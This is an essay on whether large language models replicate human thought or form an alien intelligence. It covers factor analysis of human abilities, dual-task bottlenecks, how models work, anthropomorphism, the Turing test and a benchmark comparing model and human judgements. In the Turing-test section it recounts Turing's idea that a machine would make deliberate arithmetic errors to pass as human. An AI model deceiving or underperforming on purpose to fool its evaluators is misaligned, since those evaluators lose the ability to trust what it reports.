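# Whether large language models can replicate human thought across many tasks or become an alien form of intelligence

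## Human thought and language models: the background

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The same model can translate a contract, write a program and work through a proof. This breadth gives new form to the old question of whether machines reproduce human thought or get their results in some non-human way.

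Psychologists have studied human thought for more than a century. They have found that people have many mental abilities, which are correlated with one another, and that a person who attempts two tasks at once usually loses speed or accuracy.

### Many abilities and a general factor

People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and according to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, it is among the most replicated findings in psychology. The English psychologist Charles Spearman first described it in a 1904 paper on "general intelligence". He compared boys' ranks at a preparatory school in four school subjects, music and pitch discrimination (telling which of two tones is higher). For each pair he computed a correlation, a number that is 0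 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely. Every correlation was positive, including 0.83 between classics and French and 0.64 between English and mathematics. The lowest was 0.40, between music and pitch discrimination, while music and mathematics had a correlation of 0.51.

Spearman's explanation was a single common function on which every test draws, some more and some less. In later notation each test has a loading, which measures how strongly it depends on the common factor, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings:

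r(i, j) = λ(i) × λ(j)

Loadings of 0.93 for classics, 0.89 for French and 0.75 for mathematics reproduce the three correlations among those subjects. This is weak evidence for a single factor, since three loadings can nearly always fit three correlations. English provides a better test. Its correlation with classics implies a loading of about 0.84, which predicts a correlation of 0.63 with mathematics, close to the 0.64 Spearman observed, and 0.75 with French, higher than the 0.67 he observed.

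A general factor, or g, is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given test. Spearman saw that g left some of the variation unexplained. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, what the Latin pair had in common overlapped by only about 74 per cent with what the French pair had in common. He thought such specific abilities were very small. Later researchers, with many more tests and people, found that these abilities cluster into broad groups.

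The best-known classification of these groups is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* describes three levels, with the general factor at the top, nine broad abilities in the middle and over 100 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning about unfamiliar problems ("fluid" intelligence), acquired knowledge ("crystallised" intelligence), short-term memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability. *Giftedness* reports a later version with 16 broad abilities, so the exact number deserves little weight.

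McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, gives a large example, based on the scores of 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests. The analysis yielded ten narrow factors and a general factor on which 35 of the 46 tests had loadings of at least 0.50. The result is somewhat circular, because the test designers had built the battery around the same scheme. McGrew acknowledges this criticism but considers it moot now that other researchers have found the structure in other batteries.

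Cattell, Horn and Carroll, after whom the scheme is named, disagreed about the general factor. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects the speed and efficiency of thinking, though he allowed that it could be a mathematical artefact. Horn thought it was only a statistical abstraction, and Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* sets out three possible explanations for why scores on different tests correlate. The scores may have one underlying cause. Each test may instead sample many small processes, so that any two tests share some of them. Or separate abilities may help each other grow during childhood and become correlated without a common cause. All three would produce positive correlations, which is why a century of test scores has not settled the dispute.

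A general factor describes differences between people and need not correspond to any part or process inside one person. McGrew recounts Carroll's view that abilities which do not correlate probably depend on different processes, but that it is much less safe to infer from a correlation that the processes are the same. This caution also applies to language models, whose scores researchers have analysed in the same way, with each model in place of a person.

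Thought is also multifactorial in an everyday sense. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city weighs salary against rent, a partner's career, an ageing parent and the chance that the employer will fail. These considerations have no common unit, some of them are guesses, and the decision draws on knowledge, memory and reasoning. Factor analysis shows only which abilities tend to be strong in the same people, not how a person combines these considerations.

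### Two tasks at once

Two further abilities matter when people handle several tasks. Working memory holds a small amount of information for some seconds while a person uses it, such as a carried digit in mental arithmetic. Executive control is the ability to keep a goal in mind, ignore distraction and switch between tasks. A cook who answers a child's questions while following a recipe uses working memory to keep track of the half-finished step and executive control to return to it.

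Much of what looks like multitasking is switching of this sort. To test whether people can truly do two things at once, psychologists need tasks short enough to time in milliseconds. They measure the dual-task cost, which is the loss of performance on one task when a person does a second at the same time. According to *On the importance of Task 1 and error performance measures*, this loss usually takes the form of longer reaction times and more errors.

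The classic experiment presents two signals in quick succession and asks for a separate response to each. People might first hear a tone and respond with one finger if it is low and another if it is high, then see a letter and press a key with the other hand. When the gap between the signals is long, people answer the second about as fast as they would if it came alone. As the gap shrinks, the second response slows, while the first usually changes little. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* traces the idea to early work by Telford and Welford, and puts the delay at several hundred milliseconds.

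The standard explanation, which Harold Pashler set out in an influential 1994 review, divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing the response and carrying it out. According to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, perception and movement mostly run in parallel for the two tasks, but people choose a response for only one task at a time, so the second choice has to wait for the first.

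Some invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Suppose that perception takes 100 milliseconds, choice 200 and movement 100, so that either task alone takes 400. The second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first. The person has perceived it by millisecond 150, but is busy choosing the first response until millisecond 300. The second choice then runs from 300 to 500 and the movement ends at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the second signal appeared. The wait has added 150. With a gap of 100 milliseconds the wait falls to 100, and with a gap of 200 it disappears. In general, as long as perception takes equally long in both tasks,

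delay of the second response = duration of the first choice − gap between the signals

and the delay is zero once the gap is longer than the first choice. Every millisecond taken off the gap therefore adds a millisecond to the second response. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* gives the same prediction for the "single channel hypothesis", the idea that one channel must finish with the first signal before it takes up the second.

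It is less certain that the bottleneck is a fixed feature of the brain. Besides the structural account, *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes a rival view that people adopt serial processing as a strategy. *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking* notes that the loss in performance from doing two tasks at once appears even with simple tasks and sometimes persists after extensive practice.

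Sometimes practice does help a great deal, and a study published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in June 2026 shows what may change in the brain when it does. Patrick Cox, Maximilian Riesenhuber and colleagues trained people to sort morphed pictures of cars into two arbitrary categories. An earlier conference abstract, *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization* (Cox, Scholl and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers measured brain activity after about four hours of learning and again after some 16 further hours, by which time each participant had done about 30,000 trials. Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* describes a double task in which participants sorted cars while also watching coloured disks at the edge of the screen.

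After the first few hours, sorting the cars engaged the prefrontal cortex, which supports executive control. Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026) reports that after weeks of practice, the sorting took place in the temporal cortex, which helps people recognise complex objects, and the result went directly from there to the regions that produce the response. Signals that distinguished the two categories now appeared in under 200 milliseconds. The more a participant's sorting had moved away from the prefrontal cortex, the better they coped with the second task.

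Riesenhuber calls this true multitasking. Pedro (2026), in *This Study Does Not Show That We Can Multitask*, objects that it is a textbook case of automaticity, the state in which a practised skill needs little attention. On this reading, the bottleneck remains, but one task no longer passes through it. The two largely agree on the findings, and Riesenhuber himself speaks of a bypass. But Pedro's wording is safer for a comparison with machines, because the experiment did not ask anyone to make two unfamiliar, demanding decisions at once. The link between the rewiring and better dual-task performance is also a correlation across participants, which cannot by itself show that the rewiring caused the better performance.

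### How a language model works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store everything the model learned in training.

The layers combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to take an average of the values. In the sentence "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention allows the network to add information from "trophy" to the numbers for "it". The context window is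 the stretch of text over which attention can operate. It serves some of the functions of human working memory, but in current models it can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a person can keep only a handful of items in mind.

A forward pass is one trip through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs another pass, repeating this until the answer is complete.

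Training sets a language model's weights. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, explained the first stage on WBUR's *Brainwaves* using the phrase "this morning for breakfast, I ate". A trained model should give "a bowl of oatmeal" a high probability as the continuation and "a pile of children's blocks" a very low one. The training text already contains the right continuation, because a person wrote it. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training shifts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of human text. Developers then train the model on conversations, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions.

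Mitchell attributes all of this to next-word prediction. That fits the stages she describes, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The model produces many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the token choices behind the successful attempts more probable. Predicting human text rewards a model for resembling people, but this training rewards any attempt that passes the check, even one that reaches the answer in a way no person would.

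This training has made models much better at using a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. The model can overcome this limit by writing out partial results for later passes to read. Writing down partial results helps a person multiply two long numbers in a similar way.

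An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the task, carries out the commands it writes (such as searching a database or running a program), and adds the results to its context. The harness also manages the agent's memory, for instance by saving notes to a file when the context window fills up.

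Language models compute partly in parallel and partly in series. Each layer performs vast numbers of operations at once, and the model processes many tokens of a prompt together. But the layers run one after another in a fixed order, and the model normally produces text one token at a time. This loosely resembles the way humans perceive many things in parallel but select responses one at a time. The resemblance does not establish that models share the human bottleneck, and only experiments that give them two tasks at once can show whether their performance suffers comparably.

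Language models also differ from people in that their weights normally stay fixed during use. A model can pick up a new rule from its context and apply it for the rest of a conversation, but it loses the rule when that text is gone, unless the harness has stored it or developers train the model again. In contrast, the participants who sorted cars for weeks changed the brain circuits that did the sorting. Riesenhuber argues, in the account from Georgetown University, that moving an old skill out of the prefrontal cortex lets people use it as a building block for new ones, and that current AI models lack this capacity. The claim about AI models seems right for ordinary use, since practice doesn't change the weights. It is less clearly true of training, where the weights do change and later skills can build on earlier ones.

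## What would count as replicating human thought, and what as an alien intelligence

The claim that a language model replicates human thought can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. The model might accomplish what people can, give similar answers and make similar mistakes, have abilities that correlate with one another as people's do, or use similar internal processes. Writers on both sides often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

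### Four kinds of sameness

Performance parity means that a model does as well as people on a task, by any method. A behavioural match requires the model to give the same spread of answers and make the same mistakes as people under the same conditions. A structural match requires scores on tests of different abilities to rise and fall together across a set of models in the pattern that psychologists find among people. A process match requires the model to reach its answer by the same kind of internal steps as a person.

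A child and a pocket calculator both add 47 and 38 and get 85, so the calculator has performance parity with the child on this sum. Their behaviour differs, though. The child takes longer when there is a digit to carry, and sometimes forgets to carry it and answers 75. The calculator takes no noticeable time over any sum and never makes that mistake.

An engineer could remove this difference by programming the calculator to pause, and to drop a carry as often as children do. The calculator would then match children's behaviour on addition, but not the structure of their abilities. Children who add well also tend to have larger vocabularies, an instance of the positive manifold. In a range of calculators with built-in dictionaries, the ones that add best need not have the best dictionaries. They would if the manufacturer put good parts of every kind into the expensive calculators and poor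 parts into the cheap ones. Addition and vocabulary would then correlate across the range, as they do among children, but the calculators' internal workings would be no more like a child's.

Using the same process does not guarantee the other kinds of match either. A six-year-old may use the same column method as an accountant and still get half the sums wrong.

Process is also the hardest of the four to pin down, because it depends on how finely one describes the steps. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the neuroscientist David Marr's view that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure, and the implementational level describes the physical material that carries it out. A process match is a claim about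 the algorithmic level, so the physical differences between silicon and neurons do not refute it. But an algorithm can be described coarsely or finely. Many adding circuits start from the right-hand digit and pass a carry to the left, much as the child does. The two match under that coarse description but differ under a finer one, because the child remembers that 7 and 8 make 15, while the circuit works the sum out in ones and zeros.

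The definition of a behavioural match also requires that people and models be tested under the same conditions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a dispute about grammar in which this requirement was at issue. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinet" is closer. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that several early language models were almost perfect when the noun and its verb were adjacent, but fell below chance when a three-word phrase came between them. People usually do better. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions and the models had received none. When he gave two versions of a model called Chinchilla two example sentences, the smaller did at least as well as people and the larger did better on nearly all the constructions.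 The first comparison had therefore measured a difference in preparation along with any difference in ability.

A testable claim that a model replicates human thought has to name the tasks, the group of people, the conditions and the kind of sameness. "GPT-4 has human theory of mind" names none of these precisely. "GPT-4 passes newly written false-belief stories about as often as six-year-olds do" is a checkable claim of performance parity. The choice of people matters because people differ so much. A model can match the average adult but fall well short of an expert, or match six-year-olds but nobody older.

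### Two senses of "alien"

People who call a model alien sometimes mean only that it works differently from a person. A calculator is alien in this weak sense. In the strong sense, an alien system can do things people cannot, by methods people do not use.

An intelligence is alien in the strong sense only if it thinks in a way humans do not and does things humans cannot. A simulated human brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original would finish a lifetime's research in weeks, but it would still think like a human. A program that translates a menu by a method no person uses, but no better than a bilingual person, meets only the first condition. It is unclear how strictly to take "cannot". A person with enough paper and patience can multiply two 100-digit numbers, so a calculator that does it at once is alien in the strong sense only if "cannot" means "cannot in any useful time".

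A system's capability and human-likeness on a given task can combine in six ways. The brain simulations are hypothetical, and the other examples are real or easy to build.

| Capability on the task | Works much as people do | Works differently |
|---|---|---|
| Below people | A program that adds in columns and often drops the carry | A phone keyboard that guesses the next word from the last one or two |
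| About equal | An exact simulation of a human brain | A pocket calculator on two-digit sums |
| Above people | The same simulation, a thousand times faster | AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself |

None of the real examples is an alien intelligence, because each does one narrow thing. Alien intelligence here means broad and effective capability that differs from human thought in behaviour, structure or process. A language model has the breadth, so it does not fit into a single cell. Keller and Eisenmann describe research in which engineers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The network first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin, which is how a person would probably work it out. In Lampinen's experiment, Chinchilla kept track of nested clauses that overload human memory. A model can therefore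 resemble people in recalling capitals but not in parsing sentences. It can also match people's average ratings on a task but respond quite differently when the conditions change. A sensible comparison uses a profile across tasks and kinds of sameness, because a single verdict of "human" or "alien" would leave out most of that information.

### The space of possible minds

The idea that minds could differ greatly from human ones is older than language models. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which proposed to map the kinds of systems that behave as if they had minds. He rejected a simple division between things with minds and things without, and he also rejected a smooth scale from less mind to more, because a system either has a certain mechanism or lacks it, which creates many discontinuities in the space.

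In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, warned against reasoning about AI by asking what we would do in its place. He argued that all humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds because they share one brain design. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan credits the title phrase to Sloman and takes the space to include the animals that have lived on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that engineers might build. He wanted to understand the structure of this space "in some kind of principled way", including where consciousness lies within it.

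Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers language models a different kind of intelligence from animals. His *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) responds to an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wants machines that learn from their own experience, as animals do, and he regards training on human text as a detour that adds human bias. Karpathy replies that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within the hour, which it could never learn by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled statistically from humanity's documents.

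Karpathy's *The space of minds* (2025), written two months later, attributes the difference to optimisation pressure. Natural selection shaped animals to keep a body alive in a dangerous physical world, and nothing similar shaped language models. This is a good reason to expect differences, though different pressures sometimes produce similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately. Karpathy leaves the outcome open in *Animals vs Ghosts*, where he says that further training could make the ghosts more like animals, or that they could stay permanently different and still be enormously useful, just as planes are useful despite being unlike birds. In an interview excerpted by the software developer Willison (2025), Karpathy says that developers should be making them more animal-like.

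Karpathy's ghost metaphor reflects both the human origin of a language model's training data and the nonhuman process that turns the data into a mind, if the result is one. Much of the disagreement about how closely the models resemble humans is about which of the two matters more.

### Why models might resemble people

The training data gives one reason to expect language models to replicate human thought. What a person writes depends on what they know, want and misremember, so weights that capture these patterns predict the next word better. With enough text and enough weights, training should favour a model that behaves like the people who wrote the text, including their biases and mistakes.

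The argument is stronger for behaviour than for process. The doctored calculator reproduced children's mistakes without adding as children do. Similarly, more than one internal procedure could generate the same text. The text is also an incomplete record of thinking, since authors delete their false starts, leave out what everyone knows and rarely write down how they recognised a face. The model learns from millions of authors at once, so it could closely match them as a group without resembling any one of them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks further weakens the link to human methods.

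Keller and Eisenmann are more cautious. They argue against the view that language models could not possibly think or understand, which they trace to two mistakes. The first is to infer from a simple training objective that the model's internal processing must be simple too. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced friendship and the defence of territory because these helped animals survive and reproduce. Training a model to predict text could likewise produce complicated processing, and the Dallas example suggests that it sometimes does. The same research found that a model writing verse picked out possible rhymes before it began the line that would end in one.

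The second mistake is to treat a mental capacity as something a system either has in full or lacks entirely. Their main example is theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In the standard test, a character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while the character is away, and the child being tested has to say where the character will look for it. In one study, GPT-4 performed at human level on such tasks, but it may have seen them in training. Two other studies used newly written tasks. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people in one and did about as well as six-year-olds in the other.

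Tomer Ullman had already made small changes to such stories in 2023. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so a person who reads the label forms a false belief. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, often failed to recognize that the person could now see the popcorn, and Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. A later study by Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared when the story stated that people could see inside the bag. The models had apparently failed more often to infer this from the word "transparent" than to track beliefs.

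These results come from models released in 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the reasoning in the dispute still applies. If capacities come in degrees, the failures in Ullman's tests do not prove that models lack theory of mind, just as GPT-4's successes do not prove that it has theory of mind in the human form. Keller and Eisenmann show that a confident denial is premature, but not that models think as people do.

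### Why they might not

Shalom Lappin, a computational linguist, accepts that language models equal or surpass people on many linguistic tasks but thinks they process language differently. His best evidence comes from ratings of how natural a sentence sounds. Several models' ratings correlate closely with people's, up to 0.89 when the sentence stands alone. When people read some text before the sentence, their ratings shift towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because the extra text uses up attention. This hardly happens when they see a picture first, whereas the models' ratings shift towards the middle with a picture too. Lappin argues that people filter out the irrelevant picture, while a model keeps it in the context that shapes its answer.

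He also reports a comparison of stories that people and five models wrote for the same sequences of film images. On a combined measure of coherence from 0 to 1, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. A longer prompt that asked for more detail narrowed the gap to 0.48 against 0.46. The human stories were also less predictable. When one of the models scored how surprising each text was, the human stories scored 13.6 and the machine stories between 3.1 and 4.3. The predictability result deserves less weight than it might seem to, because a language model did the scoring and text from similar models is naturally more predictable to it.

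Lappin also argues that models rely on sophisticated pattern recognition, whereas people reason more deeply and generally. The evidence for this is dated, since it comes largely from BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Keller and Eisenmann note that models have since reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that models can perform as well as very good young mathematicians, though not how they reach their answers. It is now harder to argue that models are generally weak at reasoning.

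Behavioural differences support Lappin's main claim better than behavioural similarities would support the opposite one. Two systems that ran the same procedure on the same input with the same resources would behave alike, so a real difference in behaviour means that something else differs, though not necessarily the procedure. In the dispute over nested clauses, the instructions differed, and in the transparent bag example, experience of the physical world did. A larger memory could also make the same procedure look different. Lappin thinks memory explains some of the contrast in language, because people have to discard material that a model can retain.

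Mitchell goes further and regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She recommends the methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, which also cannot reliably report their own thinking. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, is a cautionary example. He appeared to do sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof, but he was reading the questioner's posture and failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

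Mitchell's two claims are in some tension, because if the measurements are inadequate, they can't establish that the mechanisms are alien or that they are human. Her position is easier to defend as a claim about the burden of proof, that nobody should credit a model with human reasoning just because its answers look reasoned.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that "intelligence" is the right category. She and her colleagues have argued for some years that a language model is a cultural technology, like writing or the library, which lets people draw on what others have found out. Children also imitate, but they explore too, by dropping things, taking them apart and testing guesses about what causes what. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) draws this contrast through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers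 promise a village soup from a stone, and the villagers end up supplying all the ingredients.

This account fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits agents less well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as using feedback from their actions to adapt. Reinforcement learning also lets a model discover solutions that nobody wrote down. Gopnik could answer that people still choose the tasks and the rewards, whereas a toddler explores without being told to. Whether models can learn from as little evidence as a toddler is a separate question that experiments could answer.

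### The charge of anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to things that are not human. Language encourages it unusually strongly. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people rely on a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language implies a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the resulting illusion, after the pareidolia that makes people see faces in clouds. The illusion may persist even when users know they are talking to a program.

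Researchers also describe language models in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found this practice to be widespread and growing. They worry less about the words than about the assumptions that come with them, such as the idea that researchers should evaluate models on tests designed for humans. The four kinds of sameness help explain why that is risky. An employer can learn something about a law graduate from a bar examination score because people with the knowledge it tests also tend to have other abilities that a lawyer needs. The same score is less informative about a model unless the model's abilities are related in the same way. That would be a structural match, which the examination does not test.

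Adrian de Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, made the same complaint in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), for which he built and trained a small neural network inside the computer game. He used the game's map editor to build logic gates, the on-off switches that make up all digital computers (IBM, 2026). A goat standing on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. Each gate removes the goats that come in and places a new one on the output track. De Wynter also proved that the game is Turing-complete, which means that, given unlimited space and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

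De Wynter argues that a large enough herd of goats could compute whatever a language model computes, and would give the same replies to the same prompts. If the replies are enough to show that the model understands language, they also show that the goats do. Most people find this absurd, which suggests that something besides the replies, such as a chat window and a friendly tone, influenced their judgement of the model. De Wynter concludes that a study needs explicit criteria for measuring a trait, and that assuming from the outset that the trait is present or absent leads to circular reasoning. He does not conclude that models lack understanding. He recommends starting from a "null" assumption that nothing about the language model is unique.

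De Wynter also counted how often researchers ignore this. Of the hundreds of papers he had peer-reviewed over two years, 57 per cent assumed human-like traits before running any experiment, and 77 per cent of those that set out to study such traits concluded that they exist. Both figures rely on one reviewer's judgements of the papers he reviewed. The second figure would also be high if the traits were real, so it cannot show on its own that the studies were circular.

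The obvious reply is to accept that a herd of goats could think if it ran the right program. A reader commenting on *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argues that if a program is conscious, it should make no difference what it runs on or how slowly. The same would hold for reasoning. On this view, the goats seem absurd only because people picture a few dozen in a field, when a modern language model would need an unimaginable number. The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't change de Wynter's practical advice. It also shows why process match is useful. A herd that ran the same program as a language model would match human thought exactly as well as the model does, and a researcher could find out how well without deciding whether goats can understand.

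*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. People who make the first claim infer agency and experience from good performance, while those who make the second take next-word prediction and the lack of a body as proof that nothing more is going on. The paper proposes asking instead which tasks a system can reliably perform and what agency people are tacitly attributing to it.

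In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested another way out, describing a chatbot as playing a role. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains that "LaMDA is in pain", said of an early Google chatbot, is then acceptable as shorthand for a claim about the character the system is playing. This lets people talk about a chatbot's beliefs and desires without meaning it literally. It doesn't explain what the system is like when it plays the part, and a system playing a chess master would still have to find the moves.

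### What a Turing test can settle

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

In a study published in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with recent models. Each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which one was the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions gave it a human persona, but only about 36 per cent of the time without one.

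This more than fulfils Turing's prediction, but it settles little about human thought. The game tests a narrow range of behaviour, in short conversations with judges who mostly make small talk. The gap between 73 and 36 per cent shows how much the result depended on instructions about how to come across. A machine that thinks in its own way also has to hide this to win. Turing noted that a machine could give itself away by being too good at arithmetic and would have to make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is wrong by exactly one hundred, as if someone had forgotten to carry. Like the doctored calculator, the machine wins by imitating human addition.

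The best reply is that five minutes of chat is a weak version of a powerful test. Turing's judge may ask anything, so an expert with a month could teach the other party a new game, return to a remark from the first day, or ask questions that expose the differences Lappin describes. The cognitive scientist Robert French once argued that a judge could always identify a machine by asking it to rate things, since human ratings depend on associations that come from living a human life. Models now reproduce some human ratings rather well, so even that test is easier to pass than it looked. Behaviour is also most of the evidence that anyone has about other people's minds, so it would seem unfair to demand more from a machine that held up under unlimited questioning.

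The reply succeeds for behaviour. A machine that passed the month-long test would match human behaviour more broadly than anything psychologists have measured. For many practical purposes, the question of whether it thinks as people do would no longer be urgent, but it would remain open. When people judge a neighbour by behaviour, they share an anatomy and a similar childhood with that neighbour, which makes it likely that similar answers come from similar thinking. A machine lacks that background, so its similar answers are weaker evidence of similar thinking.

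## Comparing models' answers and mistakes with people's

A judge in a Turing test gives one verdict on a whole conversation. Psychology experiments allow a finer comparison, because they record how people answered each item under each condition, and researchers can give a model the same items. If the model's answers vary from item to item as people's do, and it errs on the same items, that is evidence that its behaviour matches theirs.

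### How researchers measure the match

Suppose an experiment describes several car accidents and asks participants how much each driver was to blame, from 0 to 100. Researchers give the model the same instructions and descriptions and ask it to answer on the same scale. Because a model can answer differently each time, they ask each question repeatedly and average the answers. Each accident then has an average rating from the participants and one from the model.

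The usual measure of fit is R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages. It is 1 when the averages lie on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. If people's average blame for three accidents is 20, 50 and 80, and the model's is 40, 50 and 60, R² is 1, even though the model's judgements are far less extreme. R² therefore shows whether the model orders and spaces the items as people do, but not whether it uses the scale as they do. For multiple-choice questions, researchers correlate the share of people who chose each option with the share of the model's runs that chose it.

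Averages also hide disagreement. If half the participants answer 0 and half answer 100, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly but matches no participant's answer. A second kind of measure compares the whole distributions of answers. For a scale, this is usually the earth mover's distance, the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, every answer would move 50 points on a 100-point scale, so the distance is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each option is chosen. After rescaling, both measures run from 0 for identical distributions to 1.

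Neither measure means much without knowing how well people agree with one another. Researchers split the participants at random into two halves and correlate the halves' averages. Half a group gives noisier averages than the whole group, so this correlation, r, is too low. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects it:

r′ = 2r / (1 + r)

The formula follows from treating each half's averages as a true signal plus noise. If the signal has variance T and the noise has variance N, the two halves correlate at r = T / (T + N). Doubling the number of people halves the noise variance, so r′ = T / (T + N/2), which simplifies to the formula above. For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.80, the corrected value is 0.89.

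Squaring r′ gives the human reliability ceiling on R², which is 0.79 in this example. This is the R² expected from a second group of people of the same size. A model that had learned the true averages would have a higher expected R², equal to r′ (0.89), because its answers would contain no noise of their own.

### Fifty models and 258 experiments

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most of the experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as who deserves blame, what a character knows, what a speaker meant or how objects will move. An AI agent converted each experiment into a common format, and a researcher checked the result against the original. One file generates both the web page for human participants and the prompt for the model, which reduces the risk that people and models receive different instructions. The researchers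 tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, running every item ten times.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average fit on all three kinds of material. Its R² divided by the human ceiling is the share of explainable variance it reached. Explainable variance is the variation in people's average answers that another group of people could have predicted.

| | Text | Images | Video |
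|---|---|---|---|
| Best R², all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reliability ceiling | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Share of explainable variance | 63% | 61% | 47% |
| Best R² on the experiments with enough human data | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Share of explainable variance | 64% | 56% | 25% |

The last two rows give the fairer comparison. Only 179 experiments had enough individual human answers to estimate a ceiling, and the ceilings come almost entirely from these. On this subset, xAI's Grok 4.3 narrowly led on text, and the fit on video fell from 0.43 to 0.23. The two video figures are hard to reconcile. If both averages covered every eligible experiment, the 23 video experiments outside the subset would need an average R² of about 0.97, above the human ceiling. Missing runs might explain some of this, but 0.43 probably overstates the fit.

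Random answers score between 0.03 and 0.07, so the models capture a good deal of how people judge written and pictured situations. When whole distributions of answers were compared, the smallest distance between a model and people was 0.10 on text, 0.15 on images and 0.25 on video, while two halves of a human group were 0.05 to 0.07 apart. Spreading answers evenly over all the options gives a distance of 0.26 to 0.29, so the best model barely improved on that for video.

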